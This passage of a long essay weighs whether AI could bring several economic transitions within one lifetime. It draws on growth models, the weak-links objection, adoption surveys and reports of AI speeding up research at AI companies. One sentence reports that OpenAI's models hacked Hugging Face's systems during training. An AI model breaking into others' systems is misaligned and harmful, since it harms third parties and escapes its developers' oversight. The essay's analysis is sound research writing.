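| One new general-purpose technology | One | Productivity rises above its trend after firms reorganise around AI |
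| A new method of invention | One, and later ones come sooner | Inventions per researcher rise in many unrelated fields |
| A series | Several | Each stage needs new investment and brings its own rise in productivity |

### Grading AI by size

Counting transitions gives a small one the same weight as a large one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone instead grade AI by the size of its possible effects. They call a change transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that even a determined group with plenty of resources could not undo it. They then ask how many areas of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

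| Level | Effect | Historical comparison | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important areas of life, often with higher productivity throughout the economy | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people control in ordinary language, automated decision-making |
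| Radically transformative | Change extreme enough to transform the usual measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that do most economically useful tasks or automate much of science |

The names can be confusing. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition matches the bottom row of the table, a change of growth regime. The middle row is a general-purpose technology that brings an ordinary transition.

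Grading technologies by how much they matter makes some arguments about counting them less important. Two people may disagree about whether agents and chatbots are one technology or two, yet agree that together they will matter about as much as electricity. But a grade does not measure how often people will have to adapt. Two narrow changes that affect teaching could disrupt a teacher's career more than one broad change that mostly affects other jobs.

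AI also need not move through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading directly to anything broader, whereas steam began as a general-purpose technology and went on to help drive the Industrial Revolution. If AI followed steam's path, one technology would bring changes of two different sizes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think radical change could also come without any smaller change beforehand as a warning.

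The scheme's main weakness is that it grades potential effects, so a technology can reach the top level before it has changed anything.

### A test for separate transitions

It makes sense to count a later stage of a technology as a separate transition if it needs complementary investment of its own, displaces different work, and brings a distinct rise in productivity, because people then have to adjust all over again. A later stage that does none of these things is part of the earlier transition.

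| Stages | New complementary investment? | Different work displaced? | Distinct rise in productivity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric light, then electric motors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The computer, then the internet | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
| Chatbots, then robots | Very probably | Yes | Too early to tell |

Electric light needed power stations and wires but little reorganisation of work. It replaced candles, gas and kerosene lamps, and made workplaces safer. Electric motors replaced steam engines, shafts and belts. They could use the same stations and wires as lighting, but they required new factories. The American productivity surge of the 1920s came with motors. Goldfarb and colleagues note that electricity's first uses were mainly street lighting and street railways, and that most of the growth came from later inventions.

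Motors therefore pass the test. Electricity still brought only one transition, because light on its own never forced the economy to reorganise. But demand for light led to the first central power stations, which later powered motors. Chatbots could help robots in a similar way if their revenue pays for data centres and models that robots also need.

The computer and the internet are harder to separate. The internet needed cables, servers and new kinds of business, but it ran on computers that many firms and households already owned. Computers took over calculation and typing, while the internet mostly took business from record shops and newspapers, though both changed office work. American productivity surged only once, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, when personal computers and the internet were spreading together. They shared much of their hardware and software, so it is hard to tell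 from productivity figures how much of the surge was due to each. The narrow list counts them as one technology and the broad list as two, and the test does not show that either is wrong.

Robots look like a separate transition from chatbots on the first two questions. People can use a chatbot on a phone they already own, but a firm has to buy and install a robot, and often rearrange the workplace around it. Robot developers also need data from sensors in factories and vehicles, as well as text. Robots also do different work, moving things rather than writing, programming and answering customers. Kishtainy, drawing on the economist William Nordhaus, points out that much of the economy is physical, and that AI could take over the whole economy only if it learned to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers.

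However, chatbots and robots increasingly share the same technology. Baily and colleagues describe models that take in words, pictures and sensor readings and work out how far a robot should turn a joint. We don't yet know whether chatbots or robots will raise productivity across the economy. In one field study that Baily and colleagues cite, call-centre staff became 14 per cent more productive with an AI assistant, but that is a gain in only one job.

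Agents are a less clear case of a separate transition than robots. They run on the same computers as chatbots and mostly affect the same office jobs, such as programming and medical paperwork, which suggests a single transition. But a firm that lets software act alone may have to change who approves decisions and who answers for mistakes. Azhar thinks permissions, trust and organisation now hold firms back more than the limits of the AI do. If the changes turn out to be as large as the redesign of factories around electric motors, agents may count as a separate transition from chatbots, as motors did from electric light.

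Automated research may pass the first two parts of the test but still seem to fail the third. If automated research succeeded, much of the gain would come through new medicines, materials and machines, and economists would probably credit that gain to the industries that make them.

The productivity question also works badly when transitions overlap. Suppose chatbots add one percentage point a year to growth from 2025 to 2045, and robots add one point from 2035 to 2055. Growth would be one point higher for ten years, two points higher for the next ten, and one point higher for the last ten. A single technology that started slowly, peaked and faded could produce the same figures. If the robots' contribution began in 2055 instead, ten years of ordinary growth would separate the two. Productivity figures can therefore distinguish transitions that are far apart, but several AI transitions in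 one lifetime would probably come close together. Better evidence would then be whether firms had to reorganise again and whether different people lost their jobs.

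## Could AI bring forward the technologies that come after it?

AI could bring many later technologies forward if it did almost all the work of research, including much of the physical work. The effect would be far smaller if it did only half the work, or even nine-tenths. The strongest evidence so far comes from research on AI itself. In November 2026, outside reviewers estimated that one leading developer was improving its systems nearly twice as fast as a year before, mainly because it used AI in its research.

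### A century of progress in ten years

The fullest version of the argument is by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. It has three premises:

1. AI systems will be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires.
2. Total research effort will then grow much faster than it does now, because people can copy and improve software far more quickly than they can train new scientists.
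3. More research effort will bring new technologies sooner.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that once AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, the next ten years would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress. To show how fast that is, they squeeze the years from 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. On that timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929.

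On the broad list, three to five transformative technologies arrived in each of the three 80-year lifetimes since 1770, or about four to six per century. At ten times that rate, four to six would arrive in ten years. On the narrow list, only about one would arrive in that time. Firms might still need decades to reorganise around each technology after it arrives.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the narrower prediction that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He called the result the "compressed 21st century". The speed-up is again about tenfold, but biology is a difficult field to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and other subjects where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains in drug development, which depends on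 slow experiments.

AI researchers are divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey published in 2024, asked them about a similar argument, in which AI takes over nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly right at 41 to 60 per cent. The median respondent also gave a 20 per cent chance of dramatically faster progress within two years of machines being able to outperform people at every task, and an 80 per cent chance within 30 years. Most of the disagreement about speed therefore matters less for someone counting technologies in a lifetime, since 30 years is well short of one.

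### How much more research would it take?

Economists often describe research with a simple equation, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use a version of it:

yearly improvement in technology = S × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, usually measured by total factor productivity, and S is research effort. The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate.

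Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that β is well above zero. In every industry and product they examined, research effort was rising while each researcher achieved less. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimate β at 3.1 for the whole economy, which means that each time technology doubles, the next 1 per cent improvement takes about 8.6 times as much research.

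We can use the equation to calculate how much research effort would produce a century's progress in ten years. Suppose effort has long grown at 4 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and technology has settled into steady growth.

1. According to the equation, A^β rises each year by β × S, an amount proportional to research effort.
2. In steady growth, A^β grows at the same 4 per cent rate as S. If both start at 1, each unit of research effort adds 0.04 to A^β in a year.
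3. After a century of ordinary progress, A^β has reached e^(0.04 × 100), or about 54.6.
4. To get there in ten years, A^β has to rise by 53.6, or 5.36 a year. This requires S to equal 5.36 ÷ 0.04, or 134.

Research effort would therefore have to jump 134-fold and stay there for the whole decade. In this model, progress depends only on the total amount of research, so a century's progress requires the same amount of research, however quickly people or machines do it. On the ordinary path, that amount is (e^4 − 1) ÷ 0.04, or 1,340 times the amount done in a year at the starting rate. Ten years at 134 times the starting rate gives the same total.

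The value of β makes no difference to the 134. It determines how large a century's progress is: at 3.1, technology improves about 3.6-fold.

If research effort rises gradually, it has to end much higher, because the early years contribute little. It would have to grow at a continuous rate of about 68 per cent, equivalent to 98 per cent a year compounded annually. After ten years, it would be about 915 times its starting level. The next table applies the same equation to other paths.

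| Research effort over ten years | Level after ten years | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 4 per cent a year, as before | 1.5 times | 10 |
| Doubles every two years | 32 times | 38 |
| Jumps tenfold, then stays level | 10 times | 40 |
| Jumps 134-fold, then stays level | 134 times | 100 |
| Grows 98 per cent a year | 915 times | 100 |
| Grows fivefold every year | about 10 million times | 310 |

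The table shows that when ideas get harder to find, progress speeds up by less than research effort grows. Ten times the effort brings only four times the usual progress. A single jump in effort also wouldn't speed up progress for long. If effort stayed at 134 times its old level for a second decade, that decade would bring only about 17 years' worth of ordinary progress, because the easier discoveries would be gone. Whether several technologies arrive in quick succession therefore depends on whether research effort keeps growing.

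Researchers working at the same time also duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by replacing research effort, S, with S^0.75, so that a hundred times the effort has only about 30 times the effect. They calculate that achieving a century's progress in a decade would then require research effort to rise at least 600-fold, on a path that starts with a sudden 21.5-fold jump. Without the jump, the same assumptions require a rise of about 2,700-fold, or slightly more than a doubling every year. They also cite work suggesting that part of this apparent duplication is really a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expands, a problem AI systems would not have.

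### Could research effort grow that fast?

From the trends of early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI's research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort was growing 4 per cent a year. They got the AI figure by multiplying two yearly trends. Developers were making models of a given ability about ten times cheaper to run, and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold.

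They call this 600 times faster because 2,400 per cent is 600 times 4 per cent. The gap is smaller, though still enormous, if we compare doubling times. AI's effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years, which is about an 80-fold difference.

Growth this fast could go almost unnoticed until shortly before AI overtook people. Suppose AI contributes 0.1 per cent as much to research as people do, and its contribution grows 25-fold each year. It would contribute 2.5 per cent as much as people after one year, 62.5 per cent after two, and over 15 times as much after three.

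MacAskill and Moorhouse cautiously assume that research effort grows fivefold a year for the decade after AI catches up. They also assume that electricity shortages prevent larger training runs and that AI does not speed up its own development. Research effort would still rise 10 million-fold, thousands of times more than the model requires. The argument could therefore hold even if its growth estimates were much too high, but it is much less secure if extra computing does not turn into useful research.

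Economic history gives some reason to worry about that. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that an ordinary desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Productivity has not risen in proportion, and the American economy has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution, but they estimate its growth from computing power and efficiency. A million copies of an AI system would not do the work of a million scientists if the system could not tell which experiments were worth running.

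AI might also accelerate its own improvement, and the equation above shows when this would sustain itself. Let A now stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research on it, so that S rises in step with A. The growth rate of A is then A^(1−β). Progress speeds up if β is below 1 and slows down if β is above 1, as it would at 3.1, the value for the whole economy. Estimates of β for software are lower, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration is roughly even.

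The photocopier is their example of feedback that faded. The Xerox 914, released in 1959, helped Xerox's engineers develop the next photocopier slightly faster, but nobody expected photocopiers to improve explosively.

More chips can support more AI researchers, even if software improvements become harder to find. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

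Tom Cunningham and eight other economists examined these effects in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and in its note on the paper, *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), they call their estimates very loose. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They say an acceleration could fizzle out for several reasons, such as shortages of data, computing power or experiments. But they do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

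### Weak links in research

Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti have developed the most important objection, which is that a failure or delay at one of the many tasks in production can hold up everything else. Economists call such tasks weak links. In 1986, for example, the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although nearly all its other parts worked.

A simple formula shows what weak links do to research. Suppose every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI speeds up only some of them:

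overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work AI cannot do + share AI can do ÷ speed-up of that share)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if it goes 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 91 |
| 99.9 per cent | 9.9 | 500 |

If AI did half the work instantly, research would go only twice as fast. For effort to rise 134-fold, as in the example above, AI would have to take over more than 99 per cent of the work. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can already do certain calculations very fast, but people still decide which calculations to do and which hypotheses to test.

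Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, base their forecasts on how automation has worked so far. They estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's summary of their result, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation accounts for about half of past economic growth. But as machines make a task cheaper, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on it, and the tasks that people still do matter more.

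People who accept that weak links limit growth still disagree greatly about how fast it will be. In one forecast, described in Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible only after 2100. In the same forecasters' fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts that figure at 30 per cent or more, because its author expects automation to come sooner.

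MacAskill and Moorhouse could answer that their argument already assumes AI can do almost all the thinking in research. This is a fair answer, and it matters because the last two rows of the table show that the gains become very large when AI takes over the last few tasks. But it leaves out the physical part of research.

They deal with the physical part by using a more forgiving formula:

research effort = thinking^0.7 × physical work and equipment^0.3

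With this formula, enough extra thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. If equipment and physical labour did not grow at all, a 1,000-fold rise in research effort would take a 19,000-fold rise in thinking, still far less than the 10 million-fold rise in the cautious scenario. If research instead needed thinking and physical work in fixed proportions, and physical work made up 30 per cent of it, no amount of thinking could speed research up more than 3.3-fold.

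So the same 30 per cent can be a small obstacle or an almost complete barrier, depending on how well thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the 70 per cent from the share of research spending that goes on staff. That share is a reasonable guess at how much people's work matters today, but it doesn't measure how far researchers could get by thinking harder about the same number of experiments. The right answer is probably somewhere between the two formulas and differs by field.

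They also test a more pessimistic version, in which each tenfold rise in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. A 10 million-fold rise in effort then lifts the growth rate of technology from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year. This is still more than a tenfold speed-up, but they assume that ideas never get harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear without that assumption.

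### Experiments and factories take time

Some research has to happen in order. A medicine might take ten years to design and five to test, with each new version depending on the test results of the last. Researchers could then complete six or seven versions in a century. If AI made design instantaneous, each version would still take five years to test, so they could complete only two in a decade. They could test thousands of medicines at once, but they could not use the results of a trial before it had finished.

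MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several replies. With so much thinking available, scientists could plan each experiment far more carefully and learn more from old data. Simulations could sometimes replace laboratory work. AI systems could specialise in several sciences at once and spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem. These are good reasons to expect fewer wasted experiments, but they would do little to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

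They also argue that progress could average a century's worth without every field speeding up. Enough progress in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could make up for no progress in medicine or particle physics. That may be true of an average, but such uneven progress weakens the case for expecting several new general-purpose technologies. A century's worth of mathematics in ten years might not change how people heat their homes, travel or treat disease.

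The most ambitious reply is that AI will also automate physical production. If robots could do almost all manual work, they could build laboratories, power stations, chip factories and more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion. Until now, machines have needed people to work alongside them, so a shortage of workers eventually limited how much adding machines could raise output. Robots that could replace those workers would remove that limit.

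Robots could become much cheaper as more are made. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever made has doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in the number ever made would cut their cost by about 97.5 per cent. Energy is also unlikely to run out soon, because human energy use equals roughly 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

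MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the early stages would be slower, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They also estimate that a power station or advanced factory takes one to three years to build, even without permit delays. If physical capacity doubled once in each construction period, it would grow between 10-fold and 1,000-fold in the decade after the robots worked. If physical work turned out to be what limited progress, only the faster end of that range would supply enough laboratories and equipment for a century's progress.

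Automated production therefore makes the argument more plausible over a lifetime than over ten years. If people took 15 or 20 years to build the robots and factories, a century of progress could not arrive in a decade, but someone now aged 20 could still live to see it.

### What AI has done for AI research so far

The acceleration can most easily begin in AI research, because its materials are digital and researchers can often test an idea within hours. But much of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI.

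Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* (2026). "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. It did not work fully on its own in any of the areas that Anthropic measured.

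Anthropic reported these figures about itself, and Claude helped to produce them. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic assembled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then rated how automated each task was. Even accurate ratings would not show how much faster the research went, because a task that AI leads may still have to wait for a person at the end.

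Good evidence of such waiting comes from Anthropic, which found that its AI agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026). The company also says in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) that staff can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it. Human input and code review are both weak links of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe, and they occur in the industry where AI should face the fewest such links.

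OpenAI is also trying to automate research. In a September update on this work, it said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, 2026). Safety problems like this could slow AI development even while AI speeds up the research.

The best outside evidence is METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic let METR see internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, 2026). It widened the range to 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties. METR attributed about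 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and found that growth in computing power did not explain it.

Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its pace, and METR's central estimate is also just short of a doubling. In informal polls, however, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Both figures could be right, because if AI made half the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

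METR's estimate has serious limitations. Its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to readers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the removal by saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly by how much.

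METR found that AI was mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers and was not yet making the most important contributions alone. This is consistent with an earlier METR test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In that contest, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models the improved program and up to $10,000 each to spend, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026).

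Evidence from other sciences is thinner and covers how scientists use AI, not how many discoveries they make. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), Anthropic studied 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026 and compared them with how researchers usually spend their time.

| Task | Share of researchers' working time | Share of Claude research sessions |
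|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6 per cent | 33.7 per cent |
| Writing and communication | 16 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Collecting data | 28.6 per cent | 11.5 per cent |
| Developing ideas and hypotheses | 7.1 per cent | 4.2 per cent |

Relative to the time each task takes, researchers use Claude least for collecting data and developing ideas. Collecting data takes 28.6 per cent of their time, more than any other task in the table, and in many sciences it involves physical work. If AI did everything else instantly but did not speed up data collection, research would go about 3.5 times as fast.

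AI use also differs by field. Computer scientists make up 4.3 per cent of the world's researchers but account for 32.7 per cent of research sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Researchers in medicine and the laboratory sciences use Claude less. For now, AI seems more likely to bring forward new software than new energy sources or new classes of medicines.

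## Would economies take up new technologies any faster than before?

People have tried AI faster than they tried personal computers, but most firms have not yet reorganised their work around it. Reorganising work was the slow stage with earlier technologies. By October 2026 about a quarter of American firms used AI, but in surveys that year most firms still could not identify a gain in productivity or profit. South Korea's history suggests that people can live through several transitions in one lifetime, at least when other countries have already worked out how to use the technologies.

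Slow adoption could delay change even if AI made invention much faster. Suppose five general-purpose technologies arrived over ten years, and the economy needed 30 years to adjust to each. If it could start adjusting to each technology as it arrived, it would finish 40 years after the first arrival, but handling them one at a time would take 150 years, longer than anyone lives. A real economy would fall somewhere in between, because the same managers, electricians and regulators would have to deal with all five.

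### The case for decades

In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of mines. Someone who saw it might have correctly guessed that engines would replace horses, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Engines took about a century to reach ships and railways. Railways then increased the demand for horses, because goods still had to get to and from the station. Steam engines never became light enough for most farm work, so tractors replaced horses only once they had internal combustion engines.

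Robin Hanson, whose growth modes suggest that the economy might one day double every few weeks, still expects AI to take decades to have a large effect. He argues in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here means general-purpose technology) that firms got value from steam, electricity and personal computers only after reorganising their processes. In the late 1990s, enthusiasts claimed that the internet had made the old economic rules obsolete. Hanson says the economists who disagreed were mostly right, because the internet did matter but took much longer to do so than the enthusiasts had promised.

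Hanson also points to four booms since 1900 in both American share prices and enthusiasm for automation. Three ended in about 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the current one to end soon. This is weaker evidence, because three finished booms are a small sample and a technology can keep spreading after share prices crash, as the internet did after 2000.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, made the fullest case for slowness in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages, which Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate roughly as follows:

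1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies turn it into a product, such as a program that helps people write code.
3. Individuals start to use the product, for example to make simple apps.
4. Organisations, laws and habits adapt to it.

Each stage can only go so fast, and developers often need to learn from later stages before they can improve earlier ones. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars have been in development for about twenty years, because engineers had to test each version on real roads. Medicine has similar problems. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but it missed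 two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say they would expect AI's effects to be gradual even if it advanced rapidly or improved its own design, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks. Better software alone would not get the many organisations involved to agree on a replacement.

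A new record on an AI benchmark is therefore little evidence of whether they are right, but signs that firms were reorganising quickly would count against them. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", because they want people to keep control of AI systems and think firms and governments should insist on it. A slow transition would then be partly a choice, which a competitor or another country might not make.

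A transition that takes decades is slow only by the standards of AI forecasting. If one began today and took 25 years, a child born today would still have most of their working life ahead when it ended.

### A new worker instead of a new machine

The main reply is that steam engines and electric motors are the wrong comparison, because they could not redesign the factories that housed them and people had to do it. A sufficiently capable AI might be more like an experienced bookkeeper who moves to a new country and joins a firm there. She asks how things work, learns the local rules and is useful within weeks or months, without anyone rebuilding the office for her. If AI could do the same, firms might avoid much of the reorganisation, or leave it to the AI.

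The reply is stronger where AI replaces a worker than where it helps one. An illustrator may spend years learning new drawing software, becoming a little more productive each year, but a customer who used to hire illustrators can switch to an image generator in one evening.

Part of the delay in adopting any technology comes from the skilled work needed to install it. If AI did that work, the delay would shrink by an amount that depends on its other causes. The numbers in this table are invented.

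| Cause of delay, in years | Factory | Factory with capable AI | Office | Office with capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing new procedures and software | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Training staff | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waiting for old equipment to wear out | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting for regulators | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The same AI speeds up the office's transition sixfold but the factory's only twofold. Hospitals and banks might be closer to the factory because they are closely regulated.

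New firms could avoid some of these delays. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, might adopt AI first and take business from everyone else. Similarly, much of the gain from electricity in the 1920s came from newly built plants. But an incumbent that holds a licence or owns a hospital or railway line is harder to displace than a taxi firm.

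Another weakness of the comparison with a worker is that if AI only took over existing jobs in an unchanged firm, the gain might be small, as it was when factory owners merely replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. Unlike those factories, though, a firm that could add capable workers at almost no cost might grow enormously without redesigning anything.

Some evidence could help decide whether AI is more like a machine or a worker. If it is like a machine, most of the gains should go to firms that redesign their work, and new users should need a lot of outside help. If it is like a worker, firms with old-fashioned procedures should gain about as much as firms that were digital from the start. Each new model should also need less supervision, so firms should profit sooner after buying it.

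So far AI looks more like a machine than a new employee. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models, whereas a company would rarely need such help with a new bookkeeper. Even at Anthropic, AI agents spend most of their session time waiting for human input. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that in a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, 57 per cent of American adults said somebody in their household had recently used AI, but only 4.5 per cent had used it instead of hiring a person.

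There are some signs of the other pattern. In a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*). This is a quick substitution, but it replaces a supplier rather than an employee. The household survey also reflects the models available in mid-2025, and more capable agents could quickly make its findings out of date.

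### How fast are people trying AI?

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than almost any earlier product, as Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* points out. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But that total counts someone who asks one question about a recipe the same as a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day.

About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached only 20 per cent in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor note that computers were expensive and that a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. Most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours in August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer when measured by hours.

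People can also leave a better version of a tool unused. In August 2025, nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that only 7 per cent of paying users and under 1 per cent of free users used them daily. Use rose sharply once ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically. The obstacle had been having to choose the model from a menu, which OpenAI could fix in a day, but most obstacles inside a business are harder to remove.

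The best regular figures on firms' use of AI come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks American employers every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The figures in the next table are from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the survey.

| Two weeks ending | Share of US firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3 per cent |
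| 8 March 2026 | 18.9 per cent |
| 26 July 2026 | 21.8 per cent |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6 per cent |

The increase of 7.3 percentage points took 46 weeks. Earlier figures are hard to compare because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and then broadened the question to any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that about 12 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30 per cent said yes to the new one by February 2026. If the two series were joined, at least part of the apparent boom would come from the change of wording. By October the figure for these firms had reached about 40 per cent, and the change of wording does not explain that rise since February.

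The series broke again later in October, when the bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order from President Trump. The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. The share answering "yes" was 24.2 per cent in the first survey with the new wording and 25 per cent in the next.

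Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June roughly 9 per cent were using it, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Around the end of 2025, 22 per cent expected to be using it within six months (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*), and 21.8 per cent were using it the following July. This looks more like planned adoption than a sudden rush.

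Most American firms are small, so a count of firms understates how many people work in places that use AI. The same Census Bureau paper put adoption at 18 per cent of firms, but 32 per cent when weighted by employment. Figures are similar in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, where 20.3 per cent of all firms and 52.1 per cent of large ones used AI in 2025. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* reports that the OECD expects adoption to reach about 45 per cent of all firms and more than 80 per cent of large ones by the end of the decade. Cloud computing is a useful comparison because it also needs little new equipment on a firm's premises. Amazon began selling it in 2006, and by 2025 only 54.6 per cent of firms in OECD countries were using it.

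### Has work changed yet?

Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI, mainly because they ask different people different questions. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. A Goldman Sachs survey of small American businesses put the figure at 86 per cent (*AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, The Tribune, 2026), but all the owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are not a typical sample.

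The survey results are much more consistent in showing that little has changed inside firms. Only 18 per cent of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey said they had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

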